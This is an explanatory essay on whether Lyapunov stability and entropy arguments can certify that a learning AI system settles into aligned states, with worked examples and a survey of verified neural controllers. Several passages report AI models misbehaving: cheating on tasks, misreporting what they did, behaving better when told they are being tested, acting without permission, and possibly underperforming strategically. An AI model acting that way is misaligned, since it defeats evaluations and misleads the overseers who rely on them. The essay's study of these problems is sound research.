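# Can Lyapunov or entropy arguments certify that a learning AI system settles into aligned states?

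## Lyapunov functions and entropy: the ideas needed

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path of a changing system and so proves that the system settles. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. *Lyapunov Stability*, a set of lecture notes from LTH, summarizes the idea by saying that if a system keeps losing energy, it must be stable. Entropy and free energy, two quantities from physics and information theory, can serve the same purpose for systems driven by chance. An AI system in training also changes a little with each update, and developers often keep updating it after release. The question is whether a Lyapunov-style argument could show that such a system becomes and stays aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend under some stated definition.

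Developers mostly rely on tests instead. A passed test is evidence about one version of the system on the inputs the testers tried, and the result may not carry over after the next update. *Who watches the AI watchman?*, a University of Waterloo article on the mathematician Jun Liu's work, compares a system with a Lyapunov function to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there. Releasing the ball from twenty places tests only those twenty, while a proof that the surface slopes towards the bottom everywhere inside the rim covers every release point there and all later times. The proof depends on an accurate description of the bowl, and Liu calls finding a Lyapunov function "often a notoriously difficult task".

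### Training as a changing system

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data (for a language model, roughly, how little probability it gave to the word that came next). The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the loss. In practice developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, so every step is partly noise. Most optimisers also keep a running record of recent gradients.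 Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on narrower data or towards a new objective. Where the objective is human approval, developers often train a second network, the reward model, on human judgements to score the first one's outputs. They then train the first network to score well on the reward model.

### States, equilibria and basins of attraction

The state of a system is all the information needed to predict what it does next. For a network in training, the state consists of the parameters and the optimiser's memory. If the reward model, the data or the users change in response to the network, they are part of the state too. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state into the next one, such as a training update or, in continuous time, a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state. An equilibrium is a state that the dynamics leave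 unchanged.

A pencil balanced on its tip is at an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because the slightest push makes it fall. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any path starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, paths that start close enough converge to it. The basin of attraction of a target is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to that target.

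Convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee that the equilibrium is stable. Huang's *Fundamentals of Lyapunov Theory* gives the standard counterexample, a system of two equations in which every path converges to the origin, but the origin is unstable because some paths that start very close to it first move far away. If people use an AI system while it is still learning, such a temporary departure could matter more than the eventual return.

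### Lyapunov's direct method

Most nonlinear systems have no known formula for their paths, but Lyapunov's direct method can prove stability without one. It uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The rate of change of V along a path is dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x), which one can calculate from the rule f without solving for the path. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) reproduces Lyapunov's two original theorems. If dV/dt is never positive near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable. If dV/dt is negative everywhere near the equilibrium except at the equilibrium, nearby paths also converge to it. To extend the second conclusion to every starting state, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium. Otherwise, a path could drift off to infinity while V keeps falling.

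Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* proves the convergence part by contradiction. Along any path V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the path would stay where V lies between c and its starting value V(x₀). That region is closed and bounded and does not contain the equilibrium, so V falls there at some minimum rate a > 0. After a time longer than V(x₀)/a, V would be negative, which is impossible. Hence c is zero and the path converges to the equilibrium.

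Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works a one-variable example that is worth keeping in mind:

dx/dt = x³ − x, with V = x²/2.

The equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. The rate of change of V is x(x³ − x) = x⁴ − x², which is negative between −1 and 1, except at 0, and positive outside that range. A start at 0.9 therefore converges to 0, passing 0.60 at time 1, 0.27 at time 2 and 0.10 at time 3. A start at 1.1 diverges to infinity before time 1. V has the same form on both sides of the boundary, but it decreases only on the inner side. A tester who tried fifty starting points between −0.9 and 0.9 would see all fifty converge to 0 and have no warning about 1.1.

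The basin also depends on getting the dynamics right. In a variation of the example, Tedrake supposes that the coefficient of x³ is unknown but between 3/4 and 3/2. The same V then falls for every possible coefficient only while |x| is below about 0.82. The path starting at 0.9 is no longer guaranteed to converge, and it diverges for coefficients near the top of the range. In a second variation, an unknown constant push of size up to 1/4 acts on the original system. The push moves the equilibrium, so convergence to 0 can no longer be guaranteed, but V still shows that a path starting with |x| at most 0.82 never leaves that interval, which would be enough for many purposes.

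Training moves in steps, so V must be lower after each step than before. A function that falls along the continuous flow can still rise over a step. For example, if the cubic system starts at 0.5 and moves in steps of length 3, the first step takes it to −0.625, and V rises from 0.125 to about 0.195. Mei and Bullo (2017) remark that standard textbooks mostly leave out the discrete-time theory, although researchers study discrete-time systems at least as much as continuous ones.

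### LaSalle's principle and sets of states

Often the best available V never rises but sometimes stops falling. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction falls at a rate proportional to the square of the pendulum's speed, so it stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when the speed is zero. The direct method then proves stability but not convergence. LaSalle's invariance principle says that if V never rises and the path remains bounded, the path converges to the largest invariant set inside the region where dV/dt = 0. A path that enters an invariant set never leaves it. For the pendulum, this set contains only states in which it stays at rest, because at the end of a swing gravity pulls it straight back into motion.

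But a pendulum balanced exactly upright is also at rest. The principle shows only that the pendulum ends at one of its rest positions, not which one. The training loss also never rises under gradient flow, and arguments that use it have the same limitation.

The target for an AI system will rarely be a single point, because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In that case V should be zero on the whole target set, and positive and falling outside it. If paths are bounded, the distance to the set then shrinks to zero, though the state may keep moving within the set. Tedrake gives a robotics example in which a controller swings a pendulum up from a moving cart. There V measures the gap between the pendulum's energy and the energy it would have when balanced upright. The proof shows that the pendulum converges to the whole orbit of states with that energy. This orbit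 passes through upright but does not stop there, so a second controller has to balance the pendulum. The Stanford notes point out that LaSalle's theorem, unlike most other Lyapunov-type theorems, requires dynamics that do not change with time. A training run that changes its data or step size on a schedule violates this condition.

### Systems driven by chance

Stochastic gradient descent sometimes raises V by chance, so V can't be required to fall at every step. The mathematician Harold Kushner required only that it fall on average. Qin, Cao and Anderson (2019) state his result in *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation*. If, wherever V(x) is below some level λ, V is expected to fall by at least φ(x) at the next step, and φ is never negative, then with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/λ, a system that starts at x₀, below that level, converges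 to the states where φ is zero. For example, if V starts at 0.05 and λ is 1, the system converges to those states with probability at least 95%. There is at most a 5% chance that random steps ever carry V up to λ, where the proof no longer applies.

Kushner's version assumes a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. This is a practical reason to include the optimiser's memory in the state. Qin and colleagues do not require the process to be Markov. In their version, V must still never rise on average, but it only has to show a definite average drop over some fixed number of steps.

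Noise creates a second problem by pushing the system away from the target even after it gets there. *Stochastic Approximation for Nonlinear Discrete Stochastic Control* (2023) handles this with shrinking steps. The expected next value of V is at most its current value, minus a drift term, plus a term for the variance of the noise. If the noise terms have a finite sum over the whole run, V converges to a limit with probability one, and with suitably chosen steps that limit is zero. If the steps stay the same size and the noise never dies down, the sum is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. One can then usually hope to show only that the system hovers near its target.

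### When the search for a function fails

Failing to find a Lyapunov function is no evidence that a system is unstable. Kellett surveys converse theorems, which infer the existence of a Lyapunov function from stability. By the end of the 1950s, mathematicians had largely settled the question for ordinary differential equations, showing that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function. The theorems don't give a practical way to find it. For linear systems, researchers can find one using algebra. For nonlinear systems, they usually pick a convenient family of candidates, often polynomials, and have a computer search for coefficients that work.

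The family may simply not contain the answer. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses the system

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y,

which converges to the origin from everywhere, as V = log(1 + x²) + y² shows. Yet no polynomial, and no ratio of polynomials, is a Lyapunov function for it. The reason is that x can grow enormously before it shrinks: from x = 1 and y = 10 it climbs to about 810 before it turns back. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) adds a newer case, a pair of cubic equations that is stable from every starting point and again has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

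Showing that a system fails to settle takes a separate argument. The Stanford notes use a function that never rises along any path and is lower at some state w than at the equilibrium. A path from w can't converge to the equilibrium, because the function would have to rise along it.

### Entropy, relative entropy and free energy

For Markov processes, some candidate Lyapunov functions are available without a search. They are functions of a probability distribution, so the "state" that settles is now a distribution p, which lists the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for where the system might be.

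Shannon entropy, S(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out p is, and it is zero when all the probability lies on one outcome. Relative entropy, also known as the KL divergence, measures how far p is from a second distribution q. Its formula is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and it is zero only when the two are equal. Free energy is F(p) = average loss − T·S(p), where the temperature T sets how much spread counts against loss. (Physicists have energy in place of loss.)

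Take a system that gives either acceptable or unacceptable answers and switches between the two at random, from unacceptable to acceptable at a rate of 0.9 per unit of time and back at a rate of 0.1. Wherever it starts, the probability of an acceptable answer tends to 0.9, so the steady state is q = (0.9, 0.1). Give acceptable answers a loss of 0 and unacceptable ones a loss of ln 9, about 2.197, and set T = 1. With these choices q is also the distribution with the lowest free energy. If the system starts at (0.1, 0.9), it passes through (0.5, 0.5) on its way:

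| Probabilities (acceptable, unacceptable) | Shannon entropy | Relative entropy to q | Average loss | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 1.758 | 1.978 | 1.652 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.220 | −0.105 |

As the system goes from mostly bad to mostly good, Shannon entropy rises and then falls back to its starting value. It measures only how spread out the probabilities are, without reference to a target. Pollard (2014), in *A Second Law for Open Markov Processes*, notes that Shannon entropy need not move steadily in one direction under a Markov process, though it does increase when the steady state is uniform, with every outcome equally likely.

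Relative entropy to q falls throughout. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, prove that this holds for every Markov process with finitely many states. They write the rate of change of D(p‖q) as a sum over pairs of states, in which each term is a non-negative weight times ln s + 1 − s for some positive ratio s, which is never positive. They also show that F(p) − F(q) = T·D(p‖q), which one can check against the table up to rounding. So free energy minus its minimum is a Lyapunov function exactly where relative entropy is. *Entropy* (2010) describes a family of measures like relative entropy, one for each convex function, that never rise along these processes.

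The steady state must be unique, and q must be that steady state. If the process never moved between acceptable and unacceptable answers, every distribution would be steady, and the process would stay at whichever one it started from. One can compute relative entropy to any target distribution, but the theorem guarantees a decrease only when the target is the steady state, which the process was already approaching. In the example, relative entropy to the distribution (0.5, 0.5) is zero at the halfway point and then rises to 0.368.

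Outside Markov processes, the guarantee needs a further assumption. Baez and Pollard study the replicator equation, a model from population biology in which each type grows or shrinks according to how its fitness compares with the average. In this model the relevant quantity is D(q‖p), with the order reversed. It never rises if and only if a population distributed as q would always do at least as well as the current population, given the current fitness values. To use the entropy argument, one must first show that q meets this condition.

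A distribution can also converge without any single copy of the system settling. Once p reaches (0.9, 0.1), the probabilities stop changing, but each copy keeps switching between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and over a long run it gives unacceptable ones a tenth of the time.

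## What the function would have to measure

A Lyapunov argument proves convergence to whichever states its function is zero on, good or bad. To show that an AI system becomes aligned and stays aligned, a developer would need a certificate. This is a checkable proof that the system, from its actual starting state and under its actual dynamics, reaches the aligned set (the states in which it counts as aligned) and remains there. Such a proof needs six things:

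1. A state that includes everything that affects later behaviour. If an assistant keeps notes on its users and its developer retrains it on their ratings, the notes, the ratings and the users all belong in it.
2. An aligned set, defined precisely enough to decide whether any given state belongs to it.
3. A function V that is zero on the aligned set and positive everywhere else.
4. A decrease in V, at least on average, under the updates the developer really makes, with their finite steps, random batches and changing data.
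5. A start inside the basin of attraction. It is not enough that some networks would converge. The one the developer actually has must be among them.
6. Survival under later changes, such as further fine-tuning, new tools or new kinds of user.

The fourth item already causes trouble in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was less honest about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. A function V built from those tests would have risen from one version to the next. Some Lyapunov criteria allow a temporary rise, but someone has to prove that it is temporary.

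The other items all depend on the second. Without an aligned set, there is no set on which V should be zero and no target for the basin.

### Perfect convergence to a wrong model

Suppose a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features. The right answer is always x₁, so the aligned set is the single point (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0). In the training data, however, the two features are always equal. For example, x₁ could represent how accurate an answer is and x₂ how confident it sounds.

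Write x for the common value of the features. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)x and the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x. If x² averages 1, half the mean squared error is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero at every point of the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Under gradient flow both parameters change at the same rate, −(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Their difference therefore keeps its starting value while their sum tends to 1. A model that starts at (0, 0.4) has a difference of −0.4 and ends at (0.3, 0.7). The loss falls from 0.18 to zero without ever rising.

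Training meets the standards of convergence theory, but the model errs whenever the features differ. It scores an accurate but hesitant answer (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) at 0.3 and a confident falsehood (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) at 0.7. More training on the same data would not change the weights, because the gradient at (0.3, 0.7) is zero. Training reaches (1, 0) only from starting points on the line w₁ − w₂ = 1, and a starting point drawn at random from a region of the plane has probability zero of landing on that line.

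Suppose the developer does know the target and takes the squared distance to it as V:

V = (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − w₂ − 1)².

Training shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from (0, 0.4), V falls from 1.16 to 0.98 and stays there. V is zero at the right place and never rises, but training does not bring it to zero.

Data in which the features sometimes differ would fix this. If both features average zero, have mean square 1 and have a correlation of 0.99, then the loss is zero only at (1, 0), and gradient flow converges there from every start. Convergence is slow because the error in w₁ − w₂ shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while the error in w₁ + w₂ shrinks at 1.99. At time 10 the loss has dropped by about 98%, from 0.184 to 0.004, but the parameters have only reached about (0.37, 0.63). A developer watching the loss would probably have stopped training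 by then. Somebody also had to label the cases where accuracy and tone differ, which required already knowing that accuracy was the goal.

### Stable norms that suit nobody

The gap between stable and desirable also appears when the state includes people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which every user has a personal AI assistant. Each user i has values vᵢ, and the assistant keeps a running estimate mᵢ of them. There is also a set of values eᵢ that would serve the user best in their circumstances. Users move towards their neighbours' values, towards their assistant's estimate and towards what works for them:

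dvᵢ/dt = s Σⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ) + α(mᵢ − vᵢ) + k(eᵢ − vᵢ), dmᵢ/dt = λ(vᵢ − mᵢ).

Here s is the strength of social influence, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, k is the strength of individual learning, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The sum runs over the user's neighbours.

If the eᵢ stay fixed, this system has one equilibrium and converges to it from every start, for all positive values of the four rates. The proof is short. Let uᵢ and nᵢ be the distances of vᵢ and mᵢ from their equilibrium values, and take V = λΣuᵢ² + αΣnᵢ². Then

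dV/dt = −2λ[kΣuᵢ² + sΣ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² + αΣ(uᵢ − nᵢ)²],

where the middle sum runs over connected pairs of users. Every term in the bracket is a square with a positive weight, so V falls everywhere except at the equilibrium.

The values users converge to depend on the rates of learning and social influence. Two connected users whose best values are +1 and −1 settle at plus and minus k/(k + 2s). This is ±0.33 when the two rates are equal, as they are by default in the simulations, and about ±0.05 when social influence is ten times as strong. As s grows without limit, both users approach 0, an average that suits neither of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse, and they prove that in a connected population of any size the values all tend to the average of the eᵢ as social influence grows. If individual learning dominates instead, each user ends up close to their own best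 values, but the same V certifies convergence in both cases.

The gap between an assistant's estimate and its user's values, though a natural measure of alignment, would not reveal the problem, because it is zero at the equilibrium, even a collapsed one. The gap also stays small when the best values drift. With the default settings and no social influence, the assistant's estimate trails the user's values by 0.02, while the user's values trail the moving optimum by 0.08, twice as far as they would without the assistant's influence.

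The model is deliberately simple, with linear updates and the same rates for everyone. Calling the collapse unwanted also assumes that the eᵢ are the right values to have. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model does not distinguish helpful from harmful change, and that an anchor to old values could protect people from the harmful kind. The judgement that the eᵢ are the right values comes from outside the equations, and no stability proof could settle it.

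### Where the target comes from

A function that certifies alignment has to be zero at (1, 0) and positive at (0.3, 0.7), although the training data does not distinguish between them. In general, it has to separate aligned states from states that merely score well. Anyone who could compute such a function for a given network would already have a measure of alignment, and the lack of such a measure is the original problem. Developers commonly substitute a reward model or a set of tests. A convergence proof would then show that the system settles into states that score well on the substitute, whether or not those states are aligned.

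This dilemma means that a Lyapunov argument needs a measure of alignment first. The argument would still be useful once that measure existed, because measuring the current system does not show whether later versions will be aligned.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) offers a reason why a function that measures alignment is hard to find. A learner can correct its beliefs by comparing its predictions with what happens, but no observation shows what an agent ought to value. In Qian's terms, beliefs are learnable, while goals can only be controlled by somebody or selected by the environment.

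A system can learn what its developers want, since their intentions are facts about the world, but it can do so without wanting the same things. A con artist, for example, needs accurate beliefs about what the victim wants but doesn't share those goals. Qian's claim therefore holds only in the narrower form that the data don't determine which goal the system adopts.

Qian also writes alignment as a stability condition. A developer pulls the average goal k of a population of agents towards a chosen target k\* with strength γ, while competition for resources pushes it in a direction b:

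dk/dt = −γ(k − k\*) + b.

If the push b is constant, the average settles at k\* + b/γ. With γ = 2 and b = 0.3, it permanently misses the target by 0.15. The system is stable, but around a point the developer did not choose. Qian's paper is a single-author preprint, and it reports that the formula for the miss had no application in tests on real AI agents, because the goals of capable agents did not differ enough for selection to act on them. The formula is therefore best read as a mathematical illustration. The argument about goals does not depend on it, and Qian credits the part about values to earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018).

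The most promising way around the dilemma is to require that one bad behaviour stay below some rate. A developer may be able to define that behaviour even without being able to define alignment. In the two-feature example, the developer might require that tone have little effect, say |w₂| ≤ 0.1. Testing the single input (0, 1) checks this, and the model (0.3, 0.7) fails. The bound alone permits absurd models such as (5, 0). But if the training loss is also zero, the model's error is w₂(x₂ − x₁), which is at most a tenth of the difference between the features. Low loss and one bound on behaviour together therefore limit the error in situations that never occurred in training.

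The developer still had to suspect tone, because a partial property protects only against the failure it describes, and a large network has many more than two features it could rely on. The bound must also hold throughout training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), by researchers from several organisations, presents a framework for this kind of question. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for how well its attempts turn out. Such measurements could show whether a bad trait is becoming rarer under real updates, but they do not prove that the decline will continue.

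### The alignment score

The nearest thing to a working definition of the aligned set comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They start from a set A of acceptable pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and a completion y, the text a model writes in reply. In practice human preferences or a judge model, a second AI model that grades the replies, decide which pairs belong to A. The alignment score of a model with parameters θ is

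S(θ) = average over prompts x drawn from p(x) of the probability that the model's completion y makes (x, y) acceptable.

One estimates it by sampling prompts, letting the model reply and measuring the share of replies that the judge accepts. "Acceptable" can mean safe, helpful or written in a certain style, so the definition also works for properties that are only part of alignment. Huang and colleagues then derive how S changes during fine-tuning, when it can rise or fall.

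The obvious candidate for V is 1 − S. A language model normally gives every possible string of words a nonzero probability, so 1 − S never reaches zero. The aligned set therefore has to be defined by a threshold, such as S ≥ 0.999, which can be tested by sampling. If the judge accepts all of 3,000 independently sampled replies, we can be 95% confident that S is above 0.999, but only for that version of the model, that judge and that source of prompts.

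The score depends heavily on where the prompts come from. If p(x) contains only cases where the two features agree, the model at (0.3, 0.7) gets a perfect score. An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A score of 0.999 might mean that every reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, or that the model always fails on one prompt in a thousand. In the second case, anyone who finds such a prompt can trigger the failure at will.

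The judge can also be wrong, and its errors can depend on the model. Suppose one version gives 90% good replies and the judge catches all the bad ones, so the score is 0.90. The next version gives only 85% good replies, but its bad ones are more polished and the judge accepts two-thirds of them. The score rises to 0.95 while the model gets worse. Human checks do not always help. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a review of attempts by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to be at fault at first, but closer inspection showed that it was right, because the model had reported using numbers slightly different from those in its own code.

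The same post describes a model that behaves better when told it is being tested. In a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. With one added line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If acceptable means "did not cheat", the same Fable 5.2 parameters score 0.93 with the line and 0.66 without it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one task.

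The concern extends beyond one model. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical future model, it assumed that developers could not rule out the model's ability to underperform strategically in capability tests. The score is reliable only to the extent that the test prompts match those in real use, and a model that can tell them apart can satisfy the test without belonging to the aligned set.

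### What developers ask for instead

Developers have begun to write safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

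The technical evidence concerns alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend that developers:

- review training data, both by hand and with AI agents, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task;
- track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress;
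- attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find gaps;
- monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

卜 also describes the review rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the same guidelines. A second team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause the affected training takes effect. After a serious incident, researchers are to run experiments on the training dynamics to find out how the misbehaviour arose.

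None of this is a convergence claim. The guidelines do not require anyone to show that further training moves a model towards an aligned set, or that a model already in one will stay there. The incident studies do examine the dynamics, but only after something has gone wrong. The automatic pause can stop a run that crosses a boundary the monitors can detect, which is useful, but it does not show that a run would stay within that boundary on its own.

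Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. This relies on a different kind of inference, which assumes that what happens in small runs carries over to a large one. That is an empirical bet about the dynamics. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing.

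*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, comes closer to a claim about dynamics. It lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control. Three concern test results, behaviour inside the company and whether monitors would detect subversive reasoning. The other is that training did not reward subversion. Like a decrease condition, this claim is about the direction in which updates push the model, but it is weaker because it rules out a push towards a bad state without requiring a push away from it. In the two-feature example, nothing in training favoured tone over accuracy, yet the model finished with more than twice as much weight on tone as on accuracy.

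## Working certificates for neural networks in control engineering

Control engineers already have complete certificates for some small machines that neural networks steer. The machines' targets are easy to define, such as a pendulum standing upright or a drone hovering in place, and the equations of motion come from physics. The state consists of physical quantities like angles and speeds. A network acting as the controller takes the state as input and outputs, say, how hard a motor should push. Training has usually finished before the proof is done, so the network's weights are constants in the proof and not part of the state.

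### Balancing a pendulum

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, balance a simulated pendulum of mass 1 kg and length 1 m with a motor at its pivot. Write x₁ for the angle from upright in radians, x₂ for the angular speed and u for the motor's torque, which cannot exceed 15 newton metres in either direction. Without disturbances, the equations are

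dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 9.81 sin x₁ + u.

The controller u = −20x₁ − 10x₂ is simple enough to check by hand, and it pushes against both the lean and the motion. The obvious candidate, V = x₁² + x₂², fails even though this controller works. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.1, the pendulum is leaning but already returning to upright, and the motor is speeding up its return. The speed term grows faster than the angle term shrinks, so V rises at a rate of 0.17.

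A better function is V = 21x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which falls at a rate of 1.03 at the same point. In the region where V is below 2.14, the controller's torque command stays within the motor's limit, so V falls at every state except upright. A path cannot leave this region without V rising, so every path that starts in it ends upright. This includes paths that start at rest with a lean of up to 18 degrees.

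Further out, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the controller commands a torque of 30 but only 15 is applied, and V rises. The pendulum still recovers from there, but this V cannot show it. The certified region covers only about 4% of the states that Wei and colleagues consider (all angles, at speeds up to 3 radians per second). They report 23% for a classical linear design. With one trained network as the controller and another as V, they certify between 72% and 75%, depending on the size of the network used as V.

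The result also allows for friction and a small oscillating torque on the pendulum. V then has to fall only at states more than 0.3 from the target, and the result guarantees that the pendulum ends up near upright and stays there, but does not guarantee that it comes to rest.

### Counterexamples, retraining and proof

When V is a neural network, nobody can check it by hand. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) construct V so that it is automatically zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so they only have to prove that it decreases. An optimiser searches a bounded box of states for counterexamples, which are states where V doesn't fall fast enough or from which the next state leaves the box. Training then adjusts the controller and V together on these counterexamples, and the search starts again.

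An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, so a separate program, the verifier, has to prove that every state in the box meets one of two conditions. Either V is at least some level ρ, which puts the state outside the region where the engineers claim stability, or V falls by a fixed fraction at the next step and the next state is still in the box. Any path that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there and converges.

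The verifier covers infinitely many states by computing bounds over whole boxes of states at once. For example, in the cubic system dx/dt = x³ − x from the first section, V falls at a rate of x² − x⁴. On the interval from 0.8 to 0.9, x² is at least 0.64 and x⁴ is at most 0.656, so the rate is at least −0.016, a bound too loose to show that V falls. Cutting the interval in half gives lower bounds of 0.118 and 0.066. Both are positive, so V falls throughout the interval. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier that does this with tighter, linear bounds. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor.

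Close to the target, V and its rate of decrease both approach zero, so no bound can separate them from zero. Engineers therefore usually exclude a tiny region around it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, exclude the states where V is below a small threshold and argue that this is enough for most practical needs. They also found that counterexample training needs a good starting point. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region they eventually obtained filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have landed outside it. Their first stage estimates the boundary of the basin of attraction and draws training states from both sides.

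### How large the verified systems are

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the networks on the verifier's bounds instead of on single counterexamples, which makes the final proof much faster. The percentages below give the volume of each certified region as a share of the box searched. The boxes differ between systems, so the comparison is rough.

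| System | State variables | Share of the box certified | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 88% | 1.8 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 8% | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1% | 49 seconds |
| The same drone, estimating its state from sensors | 8 | 0.1% | 0.8 hours |

For the last system, a drone, the verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes. The earlier method of Yang and colleagues took 8.9 hours on the same drone and certified a region 164 times smaller. The largest system Wei and colleagues tested, a robot arm, also has eight variables and took about 9.5 hours. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) calls the experiments of Yang and colleagues modest, though more complex than earlier ones, and quotes an outside expert, Sicun Gao, calling scalability "the key bottleneck".

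GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and some later models have more than a trillion. When we analyze where training leads, every parameter is a state variable. Cutting the range of each variable in half once gives 256 boxes for eight variables. For GPT-3, the number of boxes would have about 53 billion digits.

### Why deciding stability is hard

Faster computers will not remove this difficulty entirely. In *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011), Amir Ali Ahmadi proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard even when every rate of change is a polynomial of degree three. This means that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can give the right answer for every such system in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the system's description.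 "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when the coefficients have few digits. As of *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013), nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide the question for these cubic systems, even with unlimited time.

Searching for a polynomial V does not avoid the problem. Ahmadi showed that stable cubic systems can require polynomials of arbitrarily high degree, even with only two variables. Raising the degree does not always help either. If all terms must have the same degree, one of his examples has a suitable polynomial of degree 4 but none of degree 6. Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed that the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y from the first section has no polynomial Lyapunov function at all.

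The search also takes more computation as the number of variables grows. A standard method is to look for a V that is a sum of squares of polynomials. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) gives a formula for the size of this problem. For a V of degree 4, the size is on the order of 120 with eight variables and 167 million with a thousand.

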